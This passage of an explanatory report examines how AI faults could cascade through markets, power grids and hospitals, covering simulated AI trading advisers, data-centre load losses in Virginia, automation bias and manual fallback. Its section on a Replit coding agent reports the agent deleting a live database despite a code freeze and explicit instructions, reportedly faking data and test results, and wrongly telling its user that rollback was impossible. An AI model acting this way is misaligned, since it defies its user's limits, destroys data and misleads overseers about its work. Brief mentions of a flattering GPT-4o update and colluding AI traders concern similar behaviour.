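The main surprise concerns providers. When the advisers used many different models instead of a few, the falls in the whole market hardly changed. The models' views mostly moved money from one share to another, much as Knight's faulty program bought some companies and sold others. Market-wide selling came from the risk rules, which made many clients reduce their shareholdings at the same time, often in response to the same rise in volatility. Kohli compared several remedies, with advisers managing 5% of the market:

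| Change | Effect on the worst market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of today's mix | +0.2% (±5) |
| Spreading each client's trades over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Giving clients different risk settings | −52% (±6) |
| A breaker that caps the advisers' total trading on heavy days | −35% (±4) |
| Slower trading, different settings and the breaker together | −63% (±4) |

The combination had no measurable cost for clients. The breaker triggered on about 15% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% once the other two changes had spread out the selling. Kohli repeated the test under 14 other sets of assumptions, and the reduction was always between 59% and 70%.

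The best remedy depended on which rule the clients used. When all clients had volatility rules, varying the settings cut the worst falls by 65%, compared with 19% for slower trading. When all had loss rules, slower trading cut the worst falls by 34%, and varying the settings made no clear difference. A platform that knows which rules its clients use could therefore choose the more effective remedy.

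Having different providers did help when the error was in one provider's model. Kohli made one provider's advisers wrongly pessimistic for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients, but by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When all providers made the same error, having ten of them gave no protection, though the combined remedy roughly halved the fall. So the finding that diversity barely matters applies to ordinary differences of opinion between models, not to a faulty update to one provider's model, like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

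Kohli also replayed past crises with advisers managing 10% of the market. The advisers deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of almost 40%, by about 8.6 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, they made the low slightly shallower because they had sold early and were buying again before the market reached it. With the combined remedy, the extra fall in 2020 shrank to 2.5 points, with a margin of error of 2.6 points.

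These results all come from a model, since large-scale data on AI advisers' trades do not yet exist. The model runs in one-day steps, so it cannot show a crash that lasts five minutes. It includes other investors only through a formula for how prices respond to the advisers' trades, so none of them can buy at bargain prices or sell ahead of the advisers. The results also depend on an assumed share of clients with each risk rule. The 63% is best read as a reason to test staggered rules on real platforms.

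A supervisor might not notice the problem building up, because the simulated market's yearly volatility was 19.7% even with advisers managing 15% of the market, compared with 19.5% without them. Provider concentration did not help predict which simulated markets would have the worst falls. An index based on the advisers' total trading and public prices explained a little over half of the variation.

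### How close are autonomous trading agents?

In 2024, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that "deep trading agents" might collude or make markets more volatile, as Global Trading reported in *Monsters in the deep?*. In October 2025, he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time. He also named herding as a possible future risk and described the Bank's job as monitoring, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

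Members of Parliament criticised this as a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed, and in April *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the Bank was simulating herding. In June, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026), said in *Agents of change* that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank on simulated markets to find out which features of AI agents cause herding. Breeden also raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz,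 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

If AI agents had become important buyers, a switch that stopped only them in a crisis could leave a market as short of bids as the one in May 2010, when firms paused their programs. A general halt does not have this drawback. Whoever designs the switch would need to know who would buy in the agents' place.

Hall's tone had sharpened by November 2026. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall's warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of bids and offers. Research at the Wharton business school gives some theoretical support for the worry about collusion. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes how well-informed AI traders could coordinate to exploit investors who buy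 after prices rise and sell after they fall.

The Bank's tone has changed more than its view of how AI agents are used now. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee still considers their use in systemically important functions limited. In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 80% of firms used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial firms in general, so even the 2% may not be using their agents to trade.

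St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, reported on 20 November that traders do not expect the technology to replace them soon. They cited the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an obvious interest in that forecast, but the Bank's survey is consistent with it for now.

Synchronised selling can also happen without any AI agents. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes hedge funds that follow similar strategies in many countries' government bonds, often with borrowed money. When some of them reduced their positions in 2026, they probably helped push up French borrowing costs, although the effect on other countries was limited.

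Low adoption is only partly reassuring, because a count of firms does not measure how much they trade. In 2012, a single firm made 4 million unintended trades in 45 minutes. If Kohli's square-root relationship holds in real markets, the first AI advisers would also have a disproportionately large effect. In the simulation, a 1% market share caused over 40% as much damage as a 5% share.

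## Could an AI fault cause a large blackout?

Unlike a stock exchange, which can stop trading for 15 minutes while people check the news, a power grid cannot pause. It stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. A faulty AI could upset this balance by misleading the people who control the grid or acting in their place, or by making many data centres change their demand at the same time. Data centres in Virginia have already disconnected from the grid together on a large scale, although a broken power line, not an AI fault, set off the largest case.

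### From milliseconds to minutes

The generators in a grid spin in step, which gives the electricity its frequency of 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. If customers use more power than the stations supply, the missing energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down. They speed up if customers use less.

Suppose the machines in a grid store 400,000 megawatt-seconds of energy, and power stations that produce 5,000 megawatts (MW) suddenly fail. The shortage drains 5,000 megawatt-seconds every second, or 1.25% of the store. The energy in a spinning machine depends on the square of its speed, so the speed falls by about half that percentage. At 60 Hz, this is

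0.00625 × 60 = 0.375 Hz per second

In the eastern United States, relays start to cut off customers at about 59.5 Hz. The frequency in this example would get there in 1.3 seconds if nothing else responded. In practice, several layers of defence respond at different speeds:

| Time after a disturbance | Response |
|---|---|
| 0.03 to 0.1 seconds | Relays detect a short circuit and open breakers to isolate the line |
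| 1 to 30 seconds | Power stations adjust their output automatically as the frequency changes |
| 30 seconds to 10 minutes | A central computer sends new output targets to power stations |
| Minutes or longer | Operators start or stop power stations, switch equipment and order power cuts |

Voltage matters as well as frequency, and it differs from place to place. Heavy demand pulls the local voltage down, so utilities install capacitors to raise it. If the demand disappears, the capacitors stay connected and the voltage jumps.

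The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows that people may play little part in this sequence. According to the European expert panel that investigated it, voltage was already rising when generation in the province of Granada disconnected at 12:32:57. More power stations disconnected from 12:33:16. Many of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss pushed it higher and made the next more likely. At 12:33:21 the lines to France disconnected, and by 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the loss in Granada, both countries' mainland grids had collapsed. Automatic power cuts did not prevent the collapse. They help when there is too little generation, but they also remove demand, which tends to raise the voltage further.

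No operator could have diagnosed the problem and acted in 27 seconds. The time to act was earlier, when unusual swings in power and voltage began about half an hour before. In its final report, the panel attributed the collapse to a combination of factors, including weak voltage control, and did not attribute it to AI.

### What AI does for grid operators

The grid had automatic control long before it had AI. Relays follow fixed rules that engineers can test, such as opening a breaker when the current exceeds a limit. Utilities now use AI mainly for forecasts and advice. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists the use of AI to forecast demand and weather and to manage trees near power lines. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service and to find equipment problems before they affect customers. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone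 images.

AI comes closest to acting directly on the grid at the customers' end. Utilities use it in demand response, which pays customers to use less power at busy times, and to coordinate small resources such as home batteries. None of these published examples involves an AI system that switches high-voltage lines on its own.

The public record is incomplete, however. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, so it presumably did not already have such a list. It was concerned about wrong output, faulty configuration, cyberattacks and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. The European Union's AI Act classifies AI safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk, but this does not show how many exist.

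The danger depends heavily on which job the AI does. Suppose a forecast puts tomorrow's peak demand at 97,000 MW and the true figure is 100,000 MW. The 3,000 MW shortfall equals the output of several large power stations, but demand climbs over hours, so operators can see it exceeding the forecast and call on reserves. The error is more serious if neighbouring grids use the same forecasting model, because all of them may have planned too little generation and have none to spare. Even then, operators would usually have time to order rotating power cuts, which are much less harmful than a collapse of the grid.

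An AI system that could switch lines directly would leave operators much less time to correct a fault. Under the N-1 rule, a grid should survive one wrong switch, but a faulty AI could make several within seconds. Fixed limits on what it may switch, and how often, would contain the fault even if nobody knew why it happened.

### The silent alarms of 2003

An AI that advises operators could also mislead them by failing to warn them of trouble. Shortly after 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stopped working without giving any sign that it had failed. A later investigation of the software found that two processes had tried to change the same data at once, which left the alarm program stuck.

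Switching to a backup server made matters worse. When the main server failed at 2:41, the backup inherited the alarm program in its stuck state and failed 13 minutes later. Technical staff restarted a server at 3:08 but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working.

Meanwhile, FirstEnergy lost three important lines, at 3:05, 3:32 and 3:41, after they sagged into trees. The first was carrying less than half its permitted load. Other companies called to report signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators had no alarms and at first believed their system was normal. At 4:05:57 another major line disconnected under the extra load, and the failures then spread too fast for anyone to stop them. By 4:13, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

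The blackout spread from that last line in seven minutes, but the operators had had an hour since the first of the three lines failed. The US–Canadian task force that investigated the blackout concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05 could have prevented it. That is about 2.4% of the 61,800 MW eventually lost. Because of the alarm fault, the operators took nearly all of that hour to detect the problem.

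The software was not AI, and it did not bring down the lines. They failed because FirstEnergy had let the trees grow too tall. A tool that the regional grid coordinator used to assess the system was also out of service for much of the afternoon. But an AI adviser could cause a similar problem. A program that sorts thousands of alarms and shows operators the most urgent ones could miss a critical alarm without producing any error, so operators would see nothing wrong. A regular test alarm would reveal a program that had stopped, as FirstEnergy's had. It would be less useful against an AI model that handled the test correctly but misjudged a real emergency, so operators would also need to see the original measurements.

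### Virginia, 22 July 2026

Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres. The utility Dominion Energy owns the local grid. PJM Interconnection balances supply and demand there as part of running the wholesale grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's findings and a preliminary account from Dominion.

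At 7:56 a.m., a wire on a 230-kilovolt line pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it, apparently because incorrectly tightened bolts had caused overheating. This caused a short circuit that did not involve AI. Relays isolated it in two to three cycles of the 60 Hz current, or 33 to 50 milliseconds, as designed.

Utilities design lines to reconnect automatically after a fault, since many faults, such as those caused by lightning, clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each attempt to reconnect caused another short circuit and another dip in voltage. The last attempt came 81 seconds after the first fault. During this time, data centres in two areas disconnected from the grid and switched to backup power. Dominion recorded a first loss of 2,970 MW and a second of 1,099 MW.

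PJM's total load fell 3.8%, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. The net loss of about 3,800 MW is roughly what three million American homes use on average. This loss is less than the sum of the two waves, perhaps because some demand had returned in between. Power stations were suddenly producing too much, and the frequency rose to 60.092 Hz. PJM reduced their output and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, when the rules allow 30. Automatic equipment disconnected capacitors to lower the voltage, and within four minutes of the fault Dominion connected two reactors, which also lower it. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

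PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* says the event had no significant impact on grid reliability. It attributes the second wave to high voltage caused by the first. On that account, the event began as a common-cause failure, in which one voltage dip affected many sites, and became a cascade when the first sites left the grid and caused others to leave. In the branching model's terms, each megawatt in the first wave led to the loss of 0.37 more, well below the critical value of 1.

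The figure of 0.37 could be too high. Dominion recorded the second wave only ten seconds after the last attempt to reconnect the line, so another dip may have caused some of it directly. The recorded times are not consistent enough to tell, because PJM's figures put the lowest total demand almost a minute before Dominion's time for the second wave.

### Why so many sites acted together

A similar event on 10 July 2024 shows the mechanism more clearly. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), a POWER Magazine commentary by Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, summarises an investigation by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid. A device that protects a line against lightning failed and caused a permanent fault.

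| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fault on a 230-kilovolt line | Fault on a 230-kilovolt line |
| First fault to last | 82 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Load lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Return to the grid | After hours, for most of the load | Within 30 minutes |

In 2024 the voltage dipped six times, to between 25% and 40% of normal, for no more than 66 milliseconds each time. The customers' own equipment, not a utility's, disconnected all of the lost load.

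Most data centres have batteries that take over within a fraction of a second when there is a problem with the supply. Many also have a counter that moves the whole site to backup power after three dips within a minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 of the 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid at the third dip. The engineers who set the counters apparently hadn't allowed for a line that tries to reconnect several times after a fault.

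Each setting made sense for its own building, because switching to batteries disrupts little and a server hall crash disrupts a lot. But data-centre companies had copied the same designs from site to site, so a disturbance that triggered one counter triggered many. This monoculture in electrical equipment is comparable to one in AI models. The computers kept running on backup power, so chatbot customers would not have noticed anything.

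Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said of the 2026 event that data centres were "too sensitive" and disconnected too early. Savalia sees the 2024 event differently, and thinks the problem was two protection systems that nobody had coordinated. Savalia works for a data-centre company and would like utilities to share the work of fixing the problem, but the figures support this view, since 84% of the load stayed connected through the first two dips. It is unclear whether counters also played the main part in 2026. The first wave came 24 seconds after the first fault, just after further attempts to reconnect the line. That timing would fit with counters playing a part, but Dominion's preliminary findings do not mention them.

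The event also shows a gap in N-1 testing. The grid lost one line and no other line overloaded, so it passed in the usual sense. But a model that treats customers' demand as fixed would have missed the loss of 3,800 MW of demand.

### Could a software fault move as much load?

The simplest possibility is a fault that stops computers. Busy AI chips use far more power than idle ones, and in large training runs thousands of them start and stop together. Meta reported in 2024 that training one of its Llama models could instantly change a data centre's power demand by tens of megawatts. Utility Dive quotes a warning from NERC that large, rapid swings in load occur in normal operation as well as after grid faults.

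To compare this with July 2026, suppose computers account for 80% of a data centre's demand and use 30% as much power when idle. A fault that stopped all of the computing would cut the site's demand by

0.8 × 0.7 = 56%

A loss of 3,800 MW would then require a fault that stopped the computers in about 6,800 MW of data centres. PJM serves around 10,000 MW of large data centres, so the fault would have to reach two-thirds of that capacity within seconds, across many companies running different software. The failure of one AI model would cause a much smaller loss, because other programs would keep the remaining machines busy.

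This protection will weaken as the industry grows. PJM expects to add up to 30,000 MW of such load by 2030. The same 6,800 MW would be 17% of the new total, a share that a single large cloud company might run. A faulty update to the software that assigns that company's computing work could then cause a loss as large as the one in 2026. Customers who switched to other providers would raise demand at those providers' data centres, which would partly offset the loss but might strain the grid elsewhere.

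A fault in the software that controls the power supply could cause a blackout more directly. If the software moves a site to backup power, the grid loses the site's whole load, as happened in Virginia, and 3,800 MW of sites would be enough. A maker of battery systems might send the same faulty settings to many sites, much as CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to many computers in 2024, or a company might let an AI agent manage the power supply at all its data centres. Faulty settings could also have no effect until the next voltage dip triggered them everywhere at once. Nobody has publicly documented such an event, and no public record shows how many sites share the same equipment and settings, so its likelihood is unknown.

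Other AI programs adjust demand to suit the grid. If thousands of batteries and data centres use the same program to respond to the same price, they could all cut their demand at once and then all return at once. Spreading their responses over several minutes would help, much as it reduced the worst falls in Kohli's simulated market.

The July event showed that even a loss of 3,800 MW would not by itself cause a blackout on a grid as large as PJM's. The frequency stayed far below 61.2 Hz, the highest level at which PJM expects data centres to keep running indefinitely. High voltage is more worrying than high frequency because it drove the collapse in Spain and Portugal. The same loss might do more harm on a night with low demand and already high voltage, or in an area with few power stations able to absorb the excess. Yang and colleagues found that cascade size depends heavily on conditions,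 which is a reason not to rely on one good outcome. An AI fault could therefore contribute to a large blackout, but today it would probably need a weakened grid and a local concentration of identical equipment to cause one.

PJM's descriptions have become more alarming. In August it stressed that there had been no significant impact, and in September its head of system operations, David Souder, called this type of operation "unsustainable", according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026). By November, while asking for new rules, it described the load transfers as serious threats to the grid. These statements are compatible, because a system can handle one event well and still have little margin for a larger one.

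### Rules for staying connected

Regulators had begun to act before July. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says the organisation had seen data centres and similar customers cut their load within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) notes that this was the third in NERC's 58-year history.

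The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven actions for grid companies. They should collect data centres' protection settings, study what would happen if many sites disconnected at once, test new sites, record how sites behave during disturbances and set up direct communication with them. Grid companies had to report on their progress by 3 August, but the actions themselves are not mandatory.

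NERC wants a new reliability study when a site changes its settings or configuration, or switches from a use such as cryptocurrency mining to AI training. This would catch a planned change, but probably not an automatic software update that nobody reported.

On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file binding standards by the end of the year. NERC's drafts deal with connecting and studying data centres, communicating with them, and coordinating their protection systems. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reported in October that the drafts would cover sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reported that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in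 November.

NERC planned to leave minimum ride-through requirements, which oblige a site to stay connected through brief disturbances, for 2027. PJM did not wait. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) describes a proposal, filed on 16 November, that would apply ride-through rules to data centres of 50 MW or more from 16 January 2027. Existing sites would have at least a year to comply. An earlier version, PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), gives the following limits:

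| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time a site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| 110% to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Indefinitely |
| 80% to 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

After a dip, a site would have to return to at least 90% of its earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. The draft also bans schemes that disconnect a site solely because of the number of dips. Equipment that cannot work without a dip counter must tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds.

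A site that met the draft rules would have stayed connected throughout the 2024 voltage dips. There were six in 82 seconds, and each lasted at most 66 milliseconds, about a quarter of the time the rules require a site to withstand. Voltage then rose to 107% of normal, also within the range where a site must keep running. PJM says its proposed rules would have reduced the impact in July 2026, which seems right if data centres had followed them.

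Texas has had such a rule since 1 August 2026, and *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) reports that a NERC working group has recommended it as the starting point for standards across North America. Compliance may be slow, because some existing equipment cannot ride through a deep voltage dip, and Savalia expects that replacing it could take years. PJM's rules also exempt sites below 50 MW. Forty sites of 45 MW with the same settings could drop 1,800 MW together, more than the loss in 2024.

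Ride-through rules would do little about an AI fault. They govern how a site responds to a disturbance on the grid, but faulty software might stop a site's computers or switch it to backup power when there is no disturbance. Limits on how fast a site may change its demand would be more relevant, because batteries could spread a sudden drop over several minutes and give power stations time to adjust. PJM plans to develop such limits but did not include them in its November proposal.

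## When do people stop a cascade, and when do they speed it up?

A person can stop a cascade with one decision, such as cutting an infected hospital off from its network. But people can also speed one up by approving wrong answers, shutting down working services or rushing to buy things they fear will run out. Whether they help depends on how quickly they respond and how well they can judge the situation without the machine that failed.

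### Four steps in a response

Deciding what to do about a failure has two parts. Someone has to understand the problem, and someone needs the authority to act on it. The response time is therefore

noticing + understanding + getting authority + acting

People take longest to notice a problem when each of them sees only a small part of it. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had independently tested it. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false alarms. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that doctors see these alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge the model's overall accuracy.

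Understanding takes longer when the symptoms fit several causes, as when Cloudflare's engineers first mistook the effects of a faulty file for an attack.

Shutdowns take longer when the people who see the trouble cannot order one. When a cyberattack hit the University of Mississippi Medical Center in February 2026, the center's head learned of it from a text message very early in the morning. According to UMMC (2026), the hospital quickly shut down its network to contain the damage. If night staff had needed to wait for the offices to open, the attackers would have had several more hours to do damage.

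Acting can take longer than the other three steps together, as it did when staff had to repair computers by hand after CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) scanned hospitals' internet services from outside and found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Most services recovered within six hours, but almost 8% of the outages lasted more than two days. Of the 1,098 disrupted services, 239 directly concerned patients, including fetal monitoring and access to medical images. The internet scans could not show whether staff had found a way to work without the disrupted services.

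### Accepting a machine's wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. It weakens human checks at the moment they matter most. Three of the experiments that Sánchez reviews show large effects:

| Task | Participants | Result for comparison | Result when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating mammograms, inexperienced readers | 27 radiologists across all levels | 79.7% correct | 19.8% correct |
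| Rating mammograms, very experienced readers | Same study | 82.3% correct | 45.5% correct |
| Finding cancers that the AI had missed | 10 screening readers | 71% found without AI | 39% found with AI |
| Diagnosing written cases | 44 doctors | 84.9% average score with error-free advice | 73.3% average score |

The doctors in the last experiment had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The errors lowered their scores by 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The course evidently did not fully protect them, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

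A second reviewer may add less protection than expected. If two screening readers worked independently at the rates in the table, both would miss about 8% of these cancers without AI (0.29 × 0.29) and 37% with it (0.61 × 0.61). The true figure with AI could be higher, because the same missing prompt may mislead both.

Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched to the AI's answer 67 times. Of those switches, 38 were from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

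In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting a correct recommendation.

The size of the effect seems to depend on how easily people can check the advice and how much they care about the result. The mammogram experiment used simulated AI advice that was wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, far more often than real screening software, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, when experts did tasks like their own work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes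 when corrections took extra effort.

AI can still improve the average result. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the reading work by 44%. A hospital could reasonably adopt such a system and still be badly prepared for an update that makes the system miss cancers.

### Do people lose the skill to work without AI?

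If people get out of practice, they will also be less able to take over when the AI stops. Two studies of colonoscopy using software that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen reached different conclusions.

In a Polish study that Sánchez reviews, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI software. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the software. The study covered 1,443 examinations.

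*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% after it. For inexperienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between patients, the final rate was about the same as the first. The trial therefore found neither a loss of skill nor a lasting gain.

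The two results may be compatible, since a modest fall in the odds of finding a growth would fit both. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian data are consistent with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in those odds, and the Polish data with a fall of 11% to 47%. However, the studies counted different kinds of growth. Neither had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and neither shows what happens after many years of use.

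### Working on paper

The best evidence on manual fallback comes from hospitals, because cyberattacks regularly force them to work without their computers. These attacks are more disruptive than the loss of one AI model, which would leave a hospital's records and telephones working.

At the Mississippi hospital, staff used paper charts for nine days without Wi-Fi or phone lines, and News From The States reports that some had never worked on paper before. eSecurity Planet's *University of Mississippi Medical Center Closes Clinics After Ransomware Attack* reports that the hospital closed clinics and cancelled procedures, including some chemotherapy, but continued emergency and critical care. Bedside monitors still worked but no longer sent their readings to the central system. The attack also affected the network that coordinates patient transfers across the state, but it had backups and kept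 running, so other hospitals could still move their patients.

The hospital's revenue that month was about 20% below budget, though its leaders expected it to recover. A 2020 attack left the University of Vermont Medical Center without electronic records for 28 days and cost about $65 million, or $2.3 million a day. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that when a successful attack forces a hospital onto its backup procedures, the disruption averages more than 24 days and $10 million. Dameff, a researcher, told Mississippi Free Press that such attacks lasted three to five days a decade ago but now often last weeks to months.

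Switching to paper also creates work for later. In 2020, the Cleveland Clinic disconnected one of its hospitals to keep malware from reaching the others. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* describes how radiologists there wrote reports by hand and stored images on discs. Once the network was back, staff had to transfer the images and dictate the reports again.

Some patients cannot wait for staff to work around a failed system. In *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) collected 316 harms from 59 studies and from posts on Reddit. For people with strokes, cardiac arrests or major injuries, a delay of minutes or hours can be decisive. Others, including people with cancer or diabetes, depend heavily on digital systems and can deteriorate quickly without them. Some posts described failed ward alarms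 and electronic doors that kept staff from reaching patients, problems that paper forms do not solve. The collection cannot show how often such harm occurs, partly because an attack can also disable the systems staff use to report it.

Hospitals can keep emergency care going for weeks, but with fewer services and a growing backlog. A bank or insurer whose AI now does the work of hundreds of clerks may not have enough people to provide even a reduced service.

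### An agent that did not wait for approval

In many companies, a person has to approve a change to a live system. The approval may take only a minute, but it gives someone a chance to spot a mistake. An AI agent with permission to change the system itself can skip this step.

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. The project was under a code freeze, a ban on changes, and Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without his approval. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page says the agent also reportedly produced fake data and test results, which would make any fault harder to notice.

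Lemkin recovered the data, but a second error could have prevented this. The agent told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work. According to documentation quoted by The Stack, Replit's rollbacks include database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statement instead of relying on it.

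Most of these details come from Lemkin's posts, although Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent's explanation that it had panicked is weak evidence about the cause, because a model produces such explanations the same way it produces any other text, and they can be as wrong as the statement about the rollback.

The freeze failed because it was only an instruction, and the agent could still delete the database. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, improving rollbacks and building a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is the strongest of these measures because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions.

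The damage didn't cascade because it stayed within one project and an earlier version survived. An agent with the same access to a payment company's systems could stop thousands of shops from taking payments before anyone noticed.

### When everyone takes the same precaution

A sensible precaution for one organisation can do harm if many take it at the same time. Hospitals hit by a cyberattack often send ambulances elsewhere. After a cyberattack on Scripps Health in San Diego in 2021, ambulance arrivals at two neighbouring emergency departments rose by about a third. If every hospital in a city lost the same AI service and followed the same procedure, the ambulances would have nowhere to go. Similarly, copied settings made many of the data centres in Virginia leave the grid at once in 2024.

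Giving everyone the same instruction can also speed up a cascade. When intruders broke into Change Healthcare, a large US processor of medical claims, in February 2024, the American Hospital Association advised exposed hospitals to consider disconnecting from Optum, which ran Change Healthcare. Disconnecting could keep the intruders out, but it also cut hospitals off from Optum services that still worked. A regulator who told every bank to switch off a suspect AI model at noon would risk a similar result, and could reduce that risk by setting different times for different banks.

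Public alarm can turn a limited shortage into a wide one. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut its fuel pipeline in the eastern United States for several days after an attack on its business computers. Drivers rushed to fill up, and petrol stations ran dry even in Florida, which gets most of its fuel by sea. If a million drivers keep their 50-litre tanks three-quarters full instead of half full, they buy an extra 12.5 million litres within days without driving any further. Customers who hear that a bank's AI has failed might likewise all withdraw money, even if their accounts are safe.

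### What incident databases leave out

People's choices also play a large part in the incidents that reach public databases. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, sound or video. It linked 301 to how people used the system, 118 to development and testing, 112 to design and 9 to release, with some incidents in more than one group. Most of the harm fell on people who had not used the system.

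We can learn little about cascades from these figures. Malicious use, largely deepfakes, accounted for 198 of the incidents. Other use-related failures appeared 110 times, about as often as failures of design or development. Only six incidents involved damage to business operations or infrastructure. Li and colleagues warn that sensational cases such as deepfakes may be overreported, while companies have little reason to publish faults they find in their own tests. The databases also define an incident as a single event, so they tend to miss harm that builds up slowly.

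An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that checking models one by one misses harm that arises from how people, institutions and technology interact. It compares this with blaming the deaths from Hurricane Katrina only on the broken levee, when weakened public services and other failing infrastructure also contributed. The argument fits the cases here well, because the same wrong answer from a model does much more harm if nobody has time to check it or no manual service remains.

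### Who should report what, and to whom?

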